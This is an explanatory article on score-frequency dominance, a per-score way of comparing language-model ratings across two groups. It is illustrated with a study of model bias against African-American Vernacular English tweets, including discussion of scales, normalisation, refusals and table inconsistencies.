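# Score-frequency dominance: comparing how often each group receives each rating from a language model

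## Ratings from a language model and the comparison of two groups

Score-frequency dominance is a way of comparing the ratings that a language model gives to two groups of texts or people. For each score on the scale, such as a 1 or a 5, an auditor counts how often each group received it and notes which group received it more often. Most audits compare the two groups' average ratings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) introduced the score-by-score comparison in a study of how models rate tweets in two dialects, Standard American English (SAE) and African-American Vernacular English (AAVE).

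Two groups with the same average rating can fare differently when a decision depends on a cutoff. Suppose a model rates ten job applicants from each of two towns on a scale from 1 to 5. Every applicant from the first town gets a 3, while five from the second town get a 1 and five get a 5, so both towns average 3. An employer who interviews everyone rated 4 or higher will interview five applicants from the second town and none from the first. An employer who rejects only those rated 1 will reject half of the applicants from the second town and none from the first.

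### From a prompt to a number

A language model's rating is a number that it writes in reply to a prompt. The prompt contains the thing to rate, names a quality and explains the scale. Kondapally and colleagues told their models to analyse the content of a tweet and score it from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, among them intelligence, politeness, laziness and incoherence. A 1 meant that the content did not exhibit the trait. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 meant that it exhibited the trait at a small, moderate and high level respectively, and a 5 meant that it did so "strongly and completely". They also told the models to leave out explanations and answer in a fixed layout, so that a program could pick out the twelve numbers.

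A short ordered scale with labelled steps is called a Likert-type scale, after Rensis Likert, who developed the original in 1932 (*Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*). Survey researchers now use such scales for anything from restaurant service to depressive feelings.

A model can return a 3 for a prompt on one run and a 2 on the next, because it normally picks its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Kondapally and colleagues therefore ran every prompt five times and kept the majority-vote score, excluding refusals. They also measured how often a model repeated its score across the five runs. For DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, the figure for intelligence was 0.71 on SAE tweets and 0.56 on AAVE tweets. For the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, depending on trait and dialect. The final score doesn't show this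 variation, since a 3 can come from five 3s or from two 3s among scattered other scores. A tie-breaking rule is also needed when the five runs split two, two and one.

Another option is to remove the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model return its most probable answer each time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) did this when asking models for a yes or a no on job applicants. One run per applicant is then enough, but the model's uncertainty remains and no longer shows in the answers. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent will answer yes every time, just like a model that gives it 99 percent.

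### What an average assumes

On a 1-to-5 scale, a 4 ranks above a 3 and a 3 above a 2, but the labels don't specify how far apart these ratings are. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) drew the standard distinction between ordinal scales, which give only the order of things, and interval scales, on which equal differences between numbers also stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, while the hardness of minerals is his classic example of an ordinal one. As *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* explains, the numbers from 1 to 10 on the Mohs scale indicate which minerals a substance can scratch, but equal differences between them don't represent equal differences in hardness. A 1-to-5 rating is ordinal in the same way.

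Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth exactly as much as the step from 4 to 5. If "strongly and completely" is really twice as far above "a high level" as the other labels are from their neighbours, the 5s should count as 6s, and the average for the second of the two towns rises to 3.5, above the first town's. If the long step is instead the one between no level and a small level, the 1s should count as 0s, and the second town's average falls to 2.5, below the first town's. The twenty ratings are the same in both cases, so which town has the higher average depends on a spacing that nobody measured, while the counts of 1s and 5s are the same whatever the spacing.

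Unequal spacing between ratings occurs in practice. *Interpretation of response categories in patient-reported rating scales*, a controlled study of people with Parkinson's disease, found that respondents placed "some of the time" and "a good bit of the time" at a clearly different distance from each other than "a good bit of the time" and "most of the time". In research on machine-written text, Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments in which people rate the output of two systems. A statistical model that treated the ratings as ordinal detected real differences more often than the usual model, and did about as well with 50 texts as the usual model did with 100. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated worse failures, including false alarms and averages that put two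 groups in the wrong order. All three works concern human raters. The arithmetic is the same when a language model supplies the ratings, but the size of the errors could well differ, particularly because models have their own rating patterns.

Stevens wrote that, strictly, psychologists ought not to compute means on ordinal scales, but the practice often led to fruitful results and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He asked for caution with the conclusions. That seems right for model ratings too. The average is a useful summary when the two groups' ratings differ in a simple way, but it can mislead when their distributions differ in shape, as in the two towns.

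Stevens allowed counting how often each score occurs, even for numbers that serve only as names, such as those of football players. The counts ignore both the order of the scores and the spacing between them. A reader takes the order into account only by looking at where on the scale a group's surplus lies.

### Matched pairs

Neither averages nor counts show why two groups differ. If a model gives more 5s to one school's essays than to another's, it may be reacting to the school, or the essays may be better. Gao and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier audit of language models in hiring, which found no detectable bias by race or gender. That audit used résumés scraped from real candidates, who differed in education, experience and skills, so the effect of race was hard to separate from the effects of those differences.

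The usual remedy is a matched pair of inputs, which have the same content and differ only in the group signal, such as dialect or name. This approach derives from two methods much older than language models.

Wallace Lambert and colleagues devised the matched-guise experiment in Montreal and published it in 1960. *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014) describes the method. Bilingual speakers recorded the same text in English and in French, keeping pitch and pace as steady as they could. Listeners, who believed that every recording came from a different person, then rated each voice on traits such as intelligence, dependability and kindness. Since the speaker and message were the same, a difference in the ratings had to come from the listeners' attitudes to the language and, by extension, to the people who speak it. The 130 young Montrealers in the study, including the French speakers,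 favoured English.

The other precursor is the job-application audit. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés with distinctively White or Black names. Résumés with White names received about 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 study by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the experiment with around 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues applied the design to fourteen language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name.

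*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison of dialects to language models. Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English (SAE) and had them predict traits of the speaker. In one pair, the AAVE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the SAE text begins "I am so happy". Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs, each consisting of a real AAVE tweet and an SAE equivalent written by crowd workers.

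The method depends on how well such a pair holds content fixed. This is easy with names, because the rest of the résumé can stay identical. It is harder with dialect, which affects the whole sentence. In one pair that Kondapally and colleagues print, the SAE version has "He is upstairs right now" where the AAVE version has "He up stairs right now", which is a difference in grammar. But the AAVE version also lacks most of the punctuation and ends in "nite nite". A model that gave lower ratings to careless typing, no matter who wrote it, would also produce a gap on this pair.

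Hofmann and colleagues checked for something similar by testing texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with artificial noise. They concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their results. The models they tested ranged from GPT2 to GPT4, so I would not extend that conclusion to every later model and data set.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) added versions in two Nigerian varieties of English to 260 of the same SAE and AAVE pairs. A language model wrote those versions, and two native speakers checked them. As the paper acknowledges, their dialect features reflect what the model learned about Nigerian English, which may differ from how Nigerians write.

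Matching also makes the test less realistic. People who speak different dialects tend to talk about different things, so a deployed model will receive texts that differ in both dialect and topic. Hofmann and colleagues therefore ran a second version of their test with texts that differed in meaning. They considered the matched version more rigorous and the unmatched one more realistic, and the two gave broadly consistent results. Where the results differ, we can attribute the gap to dialect only in the matched version.

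### One text in the prompt, or two

An auditor with a matched pair can put each text in its own prompt (single rating) or both in the same prompt (side-by-side rating). Kondapally and colleagues call these absolute and contrastive. A moderation system may use single rating to score posts as they arrive, while a recruiter may use side-by-side rating to compare the candidates on a shortlist.

In single rating, the model sees only one text at a time, so the score of one text cannot depend on the other. The Montreal listeners, by contrast, heard both guises, and the experimenters had to hide that the speaker was the same. In side-by-side rating, each text is part of the context for the other, and the same tweet may get a 3 when paired with one text and a 2 when paired with another.

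The SAE and AAVE versions of the tweet about the man upstairs received the same score on six of the twelve traits, including a 3 each for intelligence. The SAE version got a 4 for articulation and a 2 for incoherence, while the AAVE version got a 2 and a 5. On aggression, the SAE version got the less favorable score, a 3 compared with a 2 for the AAVE version.

Over the whole data set, Kondapally and colleagues found wider gaps in side-by-side rating than in single rating. However, the single prompt refers only to "content", whereas the side-by-side prompt asks for the answers under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2". Some of the widening could come from these headings nudging the model towards judging people. Separating the effect of the headings from that of side-by-side rating would take a further experiment with the headings changed.

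### Covert signals, stated labels and the meaning of bias

A dialect or a name is a covert signal because it indicates a group without naming it. A stated label names the group or the dialect explicitly, as when a prompt adds that a tweet "is written in AAVE". One might expect less bias with a label, because developers may have trained their models to be careful when race is explicit.

The evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found that models produced much more favourable stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named the group than when it contained only the dialect. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probing but reported unfavourable associations for every model tested when the prompt named African Americans. Kondapally and colleagues found that labels often widened the gap in side-by-side rating. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies used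 labels. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with the name of a group of people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and left the tweet in the prompt, so the model had both signals.

Covert signals also differ in their effects. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct selected candidates with Black-coded names for a phone screen 3.01 percentage points more often than those with White-coded names, the largest gap in that direction among the fourteen models. Kondapally and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B rated AAVE tweets worse than SAE tweets. Selecting candidates for a phone screen is very different from scoring laziness, but an auditor who had tested only names would have misjudged how the model treats dialect.

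Bias here means that a rating changes with the group signal while the content stays fixed. The change may favour either group. It has to appear as a pattern over many pairs, since a single pair can differ just because the model's answers vary from run to run. The definition doesn't depend on a correct rating, so a model that gave every text a 1 would be unbiased in this sense, even though its ratings would be useless.

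The definition requires a judgement about what counts as content. This is easy for laziness, because the lack of an "is" has no bearing on how hard anyone works. For articulation or sophistication, someone could object that the model was asked to rate the wording itself, so a different score for different wording is no error. But AAVE has consistent grammatical rules of its own, and a sentence that follows them is no less articulate than its SAE counterpart. Kondapally and colleagues chose the articulation pair of traits because clinicians unfamiliar with the dialect have diagnosed its speakers with speech disorders. The argument from grammatical rules applies less well to missing full stops, so a gap on articulation is weaker evidence of dialect bias than an equal gap on laziness.

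## How the measure is computed and read

Kondapally and colleagues compute the measure for one trait and one score at a time, by subtracting the AAVE count from the SAE count:

D(s) = freq_SAE(s) − freq_AAVE(s)

Here s is a score from 1 to 5, freq is the number of ratings at that score, and D(s) is the level gap at score s. A positive D(s) means that SAE tweets received the score more often, and a negative one means that AAVE tweets did. If a model gives 700 SAE tweets and 550 AAVE tweets a 4 for intelligence, D(4) for intelligence is +150.

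Twelve traits with five scores each give 60 level gaps, arranged in a table with a row for each trait and a column for each score. The dominance pattern consists of the signs of the gaps, without their sizes, and shows which dialect leads in each cell. "Dominance" here means only that one group receives a given score more often than the other. Stochastic dominance is a different condition that concerns the running totals of the two distributions.

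### Counts and shares

Comparing counts is fair only when both groups have the same number of ratings. *Relative Frequency*, Mariana Gatzeva's section of an open statistics textbook, gives the example of interviews with 102 men and 68 women, in which 17 of the men and 13 of the women are vegan. There are more vegan men than vegan women, but only 16.7 percent of the men are vegan, compared with 19.1 percent of the women.

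The remedy is to divide each count by the group's number of valid ratings for that trait before subtracting. With n for the count at a score and N for the group's total, the level gap between groups A and B becomes

D(s) = n_A(s)/N_A − n_B(s)/N_B

The result is the difference between two shares, in percentage points. When both groups have the same total number of ratings, the count gap equals the share gap multiplied by that total, so the two gaps always have the same sign. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) also used shares instead of counts to compare how language models and human editors scored news articles, so that differing numbers of ratings would not affect the comparison.

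Shares also make the size of a gap interpretable. Kondapally and colleagues report that, in side-by-side rating, AAVE tweets received a 3 for stupidity 4,458 more times than SAE tweets. The data set has only 2,019 tweets in each dialect, so a single model with one majority-vote score per tweet could not produce that gap. The count must pool several models, several runs or both, but the paper does not specify which. Three models with one score per tweet would give each dialect up to 6,057 ratings, making the gap 74 percentage points. Five runs of one model would give 10,095 ratings and a gap of 44 points. Five runs of all three models would reduce the gap to 15 points.

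### From answers to a heat map

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 matched pairs and uses single rating. The auditor sends the model 2,000 prompts, and a program reads the score for each trait from each answer. The auditor drops answers without a usable score, most of which are refusals, and records how many came from each group. The auditor then puts the remaining scores in a table with a row for each group and a column for each score. Dividing each row by its total gives the shares. Subtracting group B's shares from group A's gives the five level gaps, and the sign of each gap shows which group has the larger share at that score.

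If the model rated each text several times, the auditor has to decide whether to tabulate every run or one voted score per text. Voting turns 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5 into a single 3, so it tends to reduce the share of scores that the model gives only occasionally. The two tables can therefore show different gaps between groups from the same answers.

The table below shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 pairs and no refusals. Gaps are in percentage points and all other figures are percentages of a group's ratings, so one point equals ten texts.

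| Score | Equal-mean: A | Equal-mean: B | D(s) | Shifted: A | Shifted: B | D(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | +20 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 25 | +10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

In the equal-mean example, both groups average exactly 3. The level gaps show that the model gave 200 more 3s to A's texts than to B's, and 100 more 1s and 100 more 5s to B's texts than to A's. In the shifted example, B received more 1s, 2s and 3s, while A received more 4s and 5s, as one would expect when a model simply rates one group somewhat higher.

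The equal-mean example has ties at scores 2 and 4. The original definition names a leading group when the gap is positive or negative but has no rule for a gap of zero, so an auditor needs a third label for ties. Ties will be rare with thousands of ratings, but a small audit can easily have several, particularly at scores the model hardly uses.

Kondapally and colleagues show the results in two heat maps, which are tables with coloured cells. The first shows which dialect leads in each cell, and the second shows the difference in counts. The second is needed because the first gives the same colour to the gaps of −5 and −10 in the table above. If the second map used shares instead of counts, readers could also compare experiments with different numbers of ratings.

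### Gaps that sum to zero

The five level gaps of a trait always sum to zero when they are in shares. Every valid rating falls on exactly one score, so A's and B's shares each add up to 100 percent, and the gaps sum to the difference between those totals. In the table, −10 + 0 + 20 + 0 − 10 = 0 and −5 − 5 − 5 + 10 + 5 = 0. Count gaps sum to the difference between the two groups' total counts, which is zero only when the totals match.

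Each group's shares add up to 100%, so no group can have the larger share at all five scores. If a group's share is larger than another's at one score, its shares at the other scores must be smaller by the same total amount. Any four of the gaps therefore determine the fifth. On a scale with only two values, such as yes and no, the two gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they count as a single finding.

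Biologists have the same problem with DNA sequencing, where the machine returns a limited number of readings however many microbes were in the sample. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, compare the machine to an area with a fixed number of slots for animals. When the slots are full, a new ladybug must displace a tiger or another ladybug. The shares of different species therefore tend to move in opposite directions even when the species have no effect on each other. The same holds for scores in an audit, because a text that receives a 3 can't also receive a 2.

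In the dialect study's single-rating results, AAVE tweets received a 2 for intelligence 1,732 more times than SAE tweets, and SAE tweets received a 3 for intelligence 1,746 more times than AAVE tweets. These gaps are almost equal and opposite, which suggests that they mostly reflect one shift from 3 down to 2 rather than two separate findings.

The constraint also limits what an auditor can infer about causes. John Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis* describes a planter that is three sixths water, two sixths soil and one sixth seed in the evening, and six ninths water, two ninths soil and one ninth seed by morning. Rain may have doubled the water, or wind may have blown away half the soil and half the seed. The shares are the same either way. In the equal-mean example, one auditor might write that the model avoids giving A's texts extreme scores, and another that it favours the middle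 score for them, but both would be describing the same five numbers. An auditor has to go back to the individual pairs to see which scores B's texts received when their partners in A received a 3.

Aitchison argued that any statement about shares should use ratios, since shares contain only relative information. Ratios would change which cells stand out. In the equal-mean example, the largest difference is 20 points at score 3, where A's share is 1.7 times B's. At scores 1 and 5 the difference is only 10 points, but B's share is three times A's. Ratios suit someone who worries about rare, damaging scores, while differences show how many texts in a hundred are involved. Either way, the same group has the larger share at each score. A ratio is zero or undefined when one group never receives a score, which is common at the ends of a scale.

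### What a sign means

Whether a lead at a score is favourable depends on the trait. In the shifted example, A's extra 4s and 5s are an advantage if the trait is intelligence, but if it is rudeness, they mean that the model rates A's texts as ruder. Kondapally and colleagues chose six favourable traits and six unfavourable ones, so the map of leaders for a model that consistently disfavoured AAVE would contain both colours. AAVE would lead at the low scores of the favourable traits and the high scores of the unfavourable ones, and SAE would lead in the rest.

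The meaning of the sign also depends on the score, and it is hardest to interpret in the middle of the scale. In the shifted example, A trails at score 3 because more of its ratings are 4s and 5s, so on a favourable trait the deficit is part of an advantage. In the dialect study's intelligence ratings, SAE tweets lead at score 3 because AAVE tweets more often received a 2, so the lead favours SAE. A reader has to check the neighbouring cells to see whether the group with fewer 3s received more high or low ratings instead.

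The highest and lowest scores are simpler to interpret because no score lies beyond them. If a group receives a larger share of 5s for intelligence, it must receive a smaller share of lower scores. But a group can receive both the highest and the lowest score more often than another group, as B does in the equal-mean example. An auditor who looked only at the 5s would conclude that the model favours B.

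### Leading in a percentage of cells

Kondapally and colleagues summarise the 60 cells as percentages of "instances". On favourable traits in single rating, AAVE tweets received low scores (1 or 2) more often than SAE tweets in 83.3 percent of instances, and SAE tweets received high scores (4 or 5) more often in 91.7 percent. An instance appears to be a cell, since six traits at two scores make 12 cells, and the two percentages correspond to 10 and 11 of them.

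The 91.7 percent figure is a share of cells, not of tweets, so it does not mean that the model preferred the SAE version in nine pairs out of ten. A cell with a lead of one rating counts as much as a cell with a lead of a thousand. Suppose that, on each of the six traits, A's 1,000 texts receive one more 5, one more 4, one fewer 2 and one fewer 1 than B's. A then leads in 100 percent of the high cells and B in 100 percent of the low ones, although the two groups' ratings are almost identical.

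Medical reviewers call this kind of summary vote counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical trials, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) describe a version that counts how many studies found benefit and how many found harm. They accept it when studies report only the direction of an effect, but warn that it gives no information about the size of effects and doesn't account for the size of the studies. An auditor of a language model already has these sizes, and so has little reason to leave them out.

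McKenzie and Brennan also require that each independent unit contribute only one result to the count. Cells don't meet this condition because the gaps within a trait have to balance and the traits overlap. The models mostly treated opposites such as politeness and rudeness as two ends of one scale. A lead in 11 of 12 cells is therefore much weaker evidence than a lead in 11 of 12 independent trials. The percentage also doesn't show whether any single gap is larger than chance would produce.

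The choice of cells can also change the percentage. Kondapally and colleagues report that in side-by-side rating, SAE tweets led at the higher scores of favourable traits in 89 percent of instances, and they describe this as part of a consistent increase over single rating. The single-rating figure was actually higher, at 91.7 percent, but the two are not comparable because side-by-side rating counts 3 as a higher score, which makes 18 cells instead of 12. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence of an increase. For example, AAVE's lead at score 1 for sophistication grew from 2,576 in single rating to 4,211 in side-by-side rating.

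### Refusals

To interpret those sizes, a reader also needs to know how many ratings each group had. Kondapally and colleagues left refusals out of the ratings and report that only LLaMA-3.1-8B refused often. In single rating, it refused 42 percent of AAVE prompts and 39 percent of SAE prompts, usually citing policies against profiling or judging individuals. Five runs on 2,019 tweets make 10,095 prompts for each dialect. If these rates apply to all of them, 5,855 AAVE ratings and 6,158 SAE ratings remain.

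If the model treated the two dialects identically whenever it answered, SAE would still have 303 more ratings, spread across the scale, and would lead in counts at every score the model used. At a score with a 40 percent share, the lead would be 121 ratings. In shares, all five gaps would be zero. Unequal refusals can also reverse a lead. If 3s made up 41 percent of the AAVE ratings and 40 percent of the SAE ratings, there would be 2,401 for AAVE and 2,463 for SAE, so SAE would lead in counts even though AAVE had the larger share.

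Refusal rates also differ between experiments. In side-by-side rating, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 11 percent of prompts. Each of these refusals removes both tweets of a pair, so the dialects keep equal totals, but the totals are about one and a half times as large as in single rating. The gap in counts would therefore grow by about half even if the gap in shares stayed the same. The sophistication gap grew by 63 percent. If the counts came from LLaMA-3.1-8B alone, the extra ratings could account for most of that growth. If they pool all three models, the totals rise by only about 11 percent, since the other two hardly ever refused, and most of the growth would be a real change in the ratings.

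A three-point difference in refusal rates is small by the standards of other studies. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about images, reports that Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8 percent of Asian people and 35.4 percent of Black people. Four of the six models had refusal rates of at most 2.2 percent for every group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among religious groups, every model it tested refused most often for Jews and Muslims.

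In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what an audit loses when it discards refusals. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, leaving 17 answers about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. With totals this unequal, raw counts would be higher for Americans at nearly every score. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea may be a special case, because the prompts could have triggered refusals related to sanctions.

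Their study also shows that a program can easily miscount refusals. In a second set of prompts, a filter that searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that had a curly one, all of them concerning North Koreans. With the error, the model appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones. The corrected figure was 1.76 times. A program that checks for a missing score instead avoids this mistake.

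Shares correct for the unequal totals, but they don't replace ratings lost to refusals. If a model refuses the AAVE version of an angry tweet but rates the SAE version, the two groups no longer have the same content, which partly undoes the benefit of matching. An auditor can restore the match by keeping only pairs in which the model rated both versions. At LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rates, that would keep 58 percent of the pairs if the refusals overlapped as much as possible, and about 35 percent if they were independent. The remaining pairs may also be unusually harmless.

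Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the results for the answers. An auditor can add refusal to the same table as a sixth column and divide by the number of prompts instead of the number of ratings. For LLaMA-3.1-8B in single rating, the gap in the refusal column is 39 minus 42, or −3 points, and the gaps at the five scores sum to +3. If the groups have equal numbers of prompts, gaps in raw counts have the same signs as gaps in these shares. The shares show how often a group receives a score out of everything it submits, which is the relevant figure if a refusal leaves a person with no rating.

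## The dialect study that introduced the measure, and later audits

Kondapally and colleagues presented their study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They describe score-frequency dominance in an appendix and base their main conclusions on average differences between the dialects. They built on a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues asked models to assign traits to speakers and make decisions about them. *Covert Racism in AI*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the models gave speakers of AAVE less prestigious jobs, convicted them of crimes more often, and more often sentenced them to death rather than life in prison for murder. Hofmann and colleagues gave the models one text at a time. Kondapally and colleagues asked whether the gap grows when a model receives both dialect versions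 of a text together, and whether further training can shrink it.

### Tweets, traits and models

The AAVE tweets come from a collection that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016, using demographic modelling to find tweets in the dialect. Sophie Groenwold and colleagues later selected tweets with a 99.9 percent confidence of AAVE authorship and had crowd workers rewrite them in SAE. Such a strict filter probably favours tweets with many features of the dialect, and a writer who uses only a few of them may face a smaller gap. Every SAE text is a rewrite of an AAVE original, so any changes that crowd workers tend to make, such as tidying the punctuation, count towards the dialect difference.

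The twelve traits form six opposed pairs: intelligence and stupidity, determination and laziness, calmness and aggression, sophistication and unsophistication, politeness and rudeness, and articulation and incoherence. The first two pairs come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 of the traits that American students attributed to various ethnic groups. The students linked intelligence, determination and aggression more often with White Americans. People today more often associate aggression with AAVE, and Kondapally and colleagues included that trait to see whether the models would reverse the old pattern. In side-by-side rating, all three models did reverse it, rating the AAVE tweets as more aggressive on average.

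The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one named in the paper as "GPT-4.0-mini". The last is presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, although the matching entry in the reference list is for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model rated the tweets in four conditions, with tweets shown singly or side by side and with or without a label naming the dialect. Five runs of each condition came to about 60,000 prompts per model.

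### Which dialect received which scores

Without labels, the dominance pattern mostly follows the stereotypes. The table below shows how often the dialect the stereotypes predict had the lead. Kondapally and colleagues report only the percentages, and the numbers in brackets are the cell counts that fit them. Low scores are 1 and 2. High scores are 4 and 5 in single rating, but 3, 4 and 5 in side-by-side rating.

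| Cells | Expected leader | Single rating | Side-by-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable traits, low scores | AAVE | 83.3% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Favourable traits, high scores | SAE | 91.7% (11 of 12) | 89% (16 of 18) |
| Unfavourable traits, low scores | SAE | 75% (9 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Unfavourable traits, high scores | AAVE | 83.3% (10 of 12) | 94% (17 of 18) |

Each condition probably has one table of 60 cells, covering either a single model or all three pooled. The percentages would also fit a count over three separate tables, one per model, which would make the first two figures for single rating 30 and 33 cells out of 36. But then all six percentages below 100 would have to correspond to cell counts that are multiples of three, which would be quite a coincidence.

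The figures for high scores aren't directly comparable, because only the side-by-side ones include the 3s. Across the whole table, though, the expected dialect led more consistently in side-by-side rating. Without the 3s, it led in 40 of 48 cells in single rating. In side-by-side rating it led in 57 of all 60 cells, and therefore in at least 45 of the same 48.

Kondapally and colleagues also give the count gaps for some individual cells. The last two columns below convert the side-by-side gaps to percentage points, assuming the counts cover either five runs of one model or five runs of all three. These conversions do not account for refusals.

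| Trait and score | Leader | Single: count gap | Side-by-side: count gap | Points, if one model | Points, if three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication, 1 | AAVE | 2,576 | 4,211 | 42 | 14 |
| Intelligence, 3 | SAE | 1,746 | 3,447 | 34 | 11 |
| Stupidity, 3 | AAVE | 1,366 | 4,458 | 44 | 15 |
| Incoherence, 4 | AAVE | 769 | 3,226 | 32 | 11 |

The stupidity gap more than tripled, and it is at 3, the middle of the scale, defined as "a moderate level". A moderation system would catch these extra 3s only if it acted on 3s as well as 4s and 5s. For incoherence, the largest gap that Kondapally and colleagues mention in single rating was at 3, where AAVE led by 2,072. The much larger gap at 4 in side-by-side rating suggests that the comparison raised the scores of many AAVE tweets by another point.

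Single rating also gave SAE a lead of 912 at score 4 for calmness. The paper describes AAVE as leading at scores 1 to 3 on the favourable traits in single rating, but SAE has a large lead at score 3 for intelligence.

### Average differences and an attempt to remove them

The main results use Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. Here, d is the average difference between the SAE and AAVE scores in each pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

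In single rating, all three models favoured SAE on articulation, with d between about 0.59 and 0.69, but d stayed below 0.2 for determination. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the weakest effects overall, with d below 0.5 on three quarters of the traits. In side-by-side rating, DeepSeek-V3's d exceeded 0.5 on every trait except determination, and its average d was 52 percent higher than in single rating. The study's two other measures, the counterfactual gap and a comparison of the model's probabilities called the Q value, also differed between the dialects.

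When DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets side by side, it gave SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and AAVE tweets 1.83, almost one and a half points lower on a five-point scale. It gave the two dialects nearly the same average for determination, 3.03 and 3.00, but rated AAVE tweets much higher for laziness, at 3.02 compared with 2.12. An audit that asked only about determination would have found almost no difference between the dialects, even though determination is supposed to be the opposite of laziness.

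Kondapally and colleagues also tested two other versions of LLaMA. Both favoured the same dialect as LLaMA-3.1-8B on each trait, but showed smaller side-by-side effects when the prompt had no labels. The researchers acknowledge that side-by-side rating did not consistently amplify the bias in these versions.

They then tried to remove the gap in LLaMA-3.1-8B by training it to give both versions of each tweet the score that the original model had given the SAE version in single rating. This reduced d for half of the traits in single rating. In side-by-side rating, it reduced d for four traits and increased it for the other eight.

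It is unclear which traits improved in single rating. The introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the successes, but the results section lists all three among the traits whose gaps grew. The averages before and after training may also cover rather different tweets, because the original model refused 42 percent of AAVE prompts in single rating, while the trained model refused only about 5 percent. The safest conclusion is that training on single ratings did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ones.

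### Working out what the counts refer to

The table of average side-by-side ratings gives a mean and a standard deviation for each model, dialect and trait. If it covers the same ratings as the heat map, it helps to narrow down which models and runs the count gaps combine.

Suppose first that the counts pool the majority votes of all three models. Each dialect then has at most 3 × 2,019 = 6,057 ratings. AAVE tweets must have received a 3 for stupidity at least 4,458 times, which leaves at most 1,599 other ratings. Even if all of those were 1s, the AAVE average would be

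(4,458 × 3 + 1,599 × 1) / 6,057 ≈ 2.47

But the table gives AAVE averages for stupidity of 1.86 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 2.08 for "GPT-4.0-mini" and 2.81 for DeepSeek-V3. These average 2.25, which is too low for the counts to be pooled majority votes. Refusals would make the mismatch worse, because fewer ratings would mean a larger share of 3s.

That leaves individual runs. If they are five runs of one model, then by the same reasoning that model must be DeepSeek-V3. At least 44 percent of the model's AAVE ratings for stupidity would be 3s, so its average would be at least 1.88. This narrowly rules out LLaMA-3.1-8B, and by a wider margin once its refusals are excluded. The GPT model's average of 2.08 is high enough, but with 44 percent 3s its standard deviation would have to be at least 0.89, and in the table it is 0.58.

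The other possibility is five runs of all three models, so the gap of 4,458 could be a very large difference in one model or a moderate one across three.

A pooled heat map would also hide disagreement between the models. In the table of averages, "GPT-4.0-mini" rated SAE tweets as more incoherent than AAVE tweets (2.80 compared with 2.22), while the other two models did the opposite. Averaged over the three models, AAVE tweets were still rated 0.68 points more incoherent.

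The exception may be a misprint. According to the main text, this model gave SAE tweets lower scores on the unfavourable traits, and swapping the two numbers would make the table agree. The table certainly has another error, because it lists the same model's aggression ratings for SAE as averaging 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings that average 1.20 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.87, which occurs when 95 percent of them are 1s and the rest are 5s.

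These problems don't overturn the main finding, since many of the averages and effect sizes also support it, but they limit what readers can conclude from any single count. Kondapally and colleagues state that their code is public, but the quickest fix would be a table of counts and totals for each model.

### Results with dialect labels

The labelled conditions are harder to interpret because the text and the captions conflict. For single rating with labels, the appendix text says that SAE tweets often receive a 1 for favourable traits such as intelligence, and that AAVE tweets more often receive 4s and 5s on some traits, both favourable and unfavourable. The heat map's caption says nearly the reverse, that for favourable traits SAE tweets more often receive high scores and AAVE tweets more often receive low ones, so the two can't both describe the overall pattern.

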